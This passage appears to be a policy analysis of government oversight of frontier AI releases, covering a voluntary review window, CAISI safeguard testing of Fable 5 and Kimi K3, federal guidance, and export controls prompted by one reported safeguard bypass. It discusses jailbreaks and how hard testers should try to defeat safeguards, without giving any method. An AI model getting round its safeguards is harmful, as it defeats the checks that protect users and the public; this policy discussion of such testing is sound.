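Astra was an early opportunity to use the voluntary government review. If a review had begun when OpenAI announced its concerns on 7 August and lasted the full 30 days, it would have ended on 6 September, three days after the launch. It could have ended before the launch if it had started earlier, but under a voluntary system the developer decides whether to do that. Outsiders also can't check whether the benchmark's threshold is sensible, because the benchmark is classified.

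CAISI tests models and safeguards but does not approve them. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, but it is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 is easier to weigh because the institutes published it themselves, with scores. Anthropic has promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide technical staff to help with the testing.

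In October, CISA and the NSA led the publication of guidance recommending independent testing and tighter controls on test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The same month, Senators Cantwell and Rounds sent a letter urging the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The guidance is voluntary and the letter is a request, so neither requires a developer to let an outsider test a model before releasing it.

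The export controls on Fable 5 showed that the government can shut down a model without licensing power. It acted on one report about one bypass, ten days after the President signed an order that disclaimed such power. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. It also points out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. Such a standard would have to specify how hard testers should try to bypass the safeguards and which freely available models they should compare the results with.
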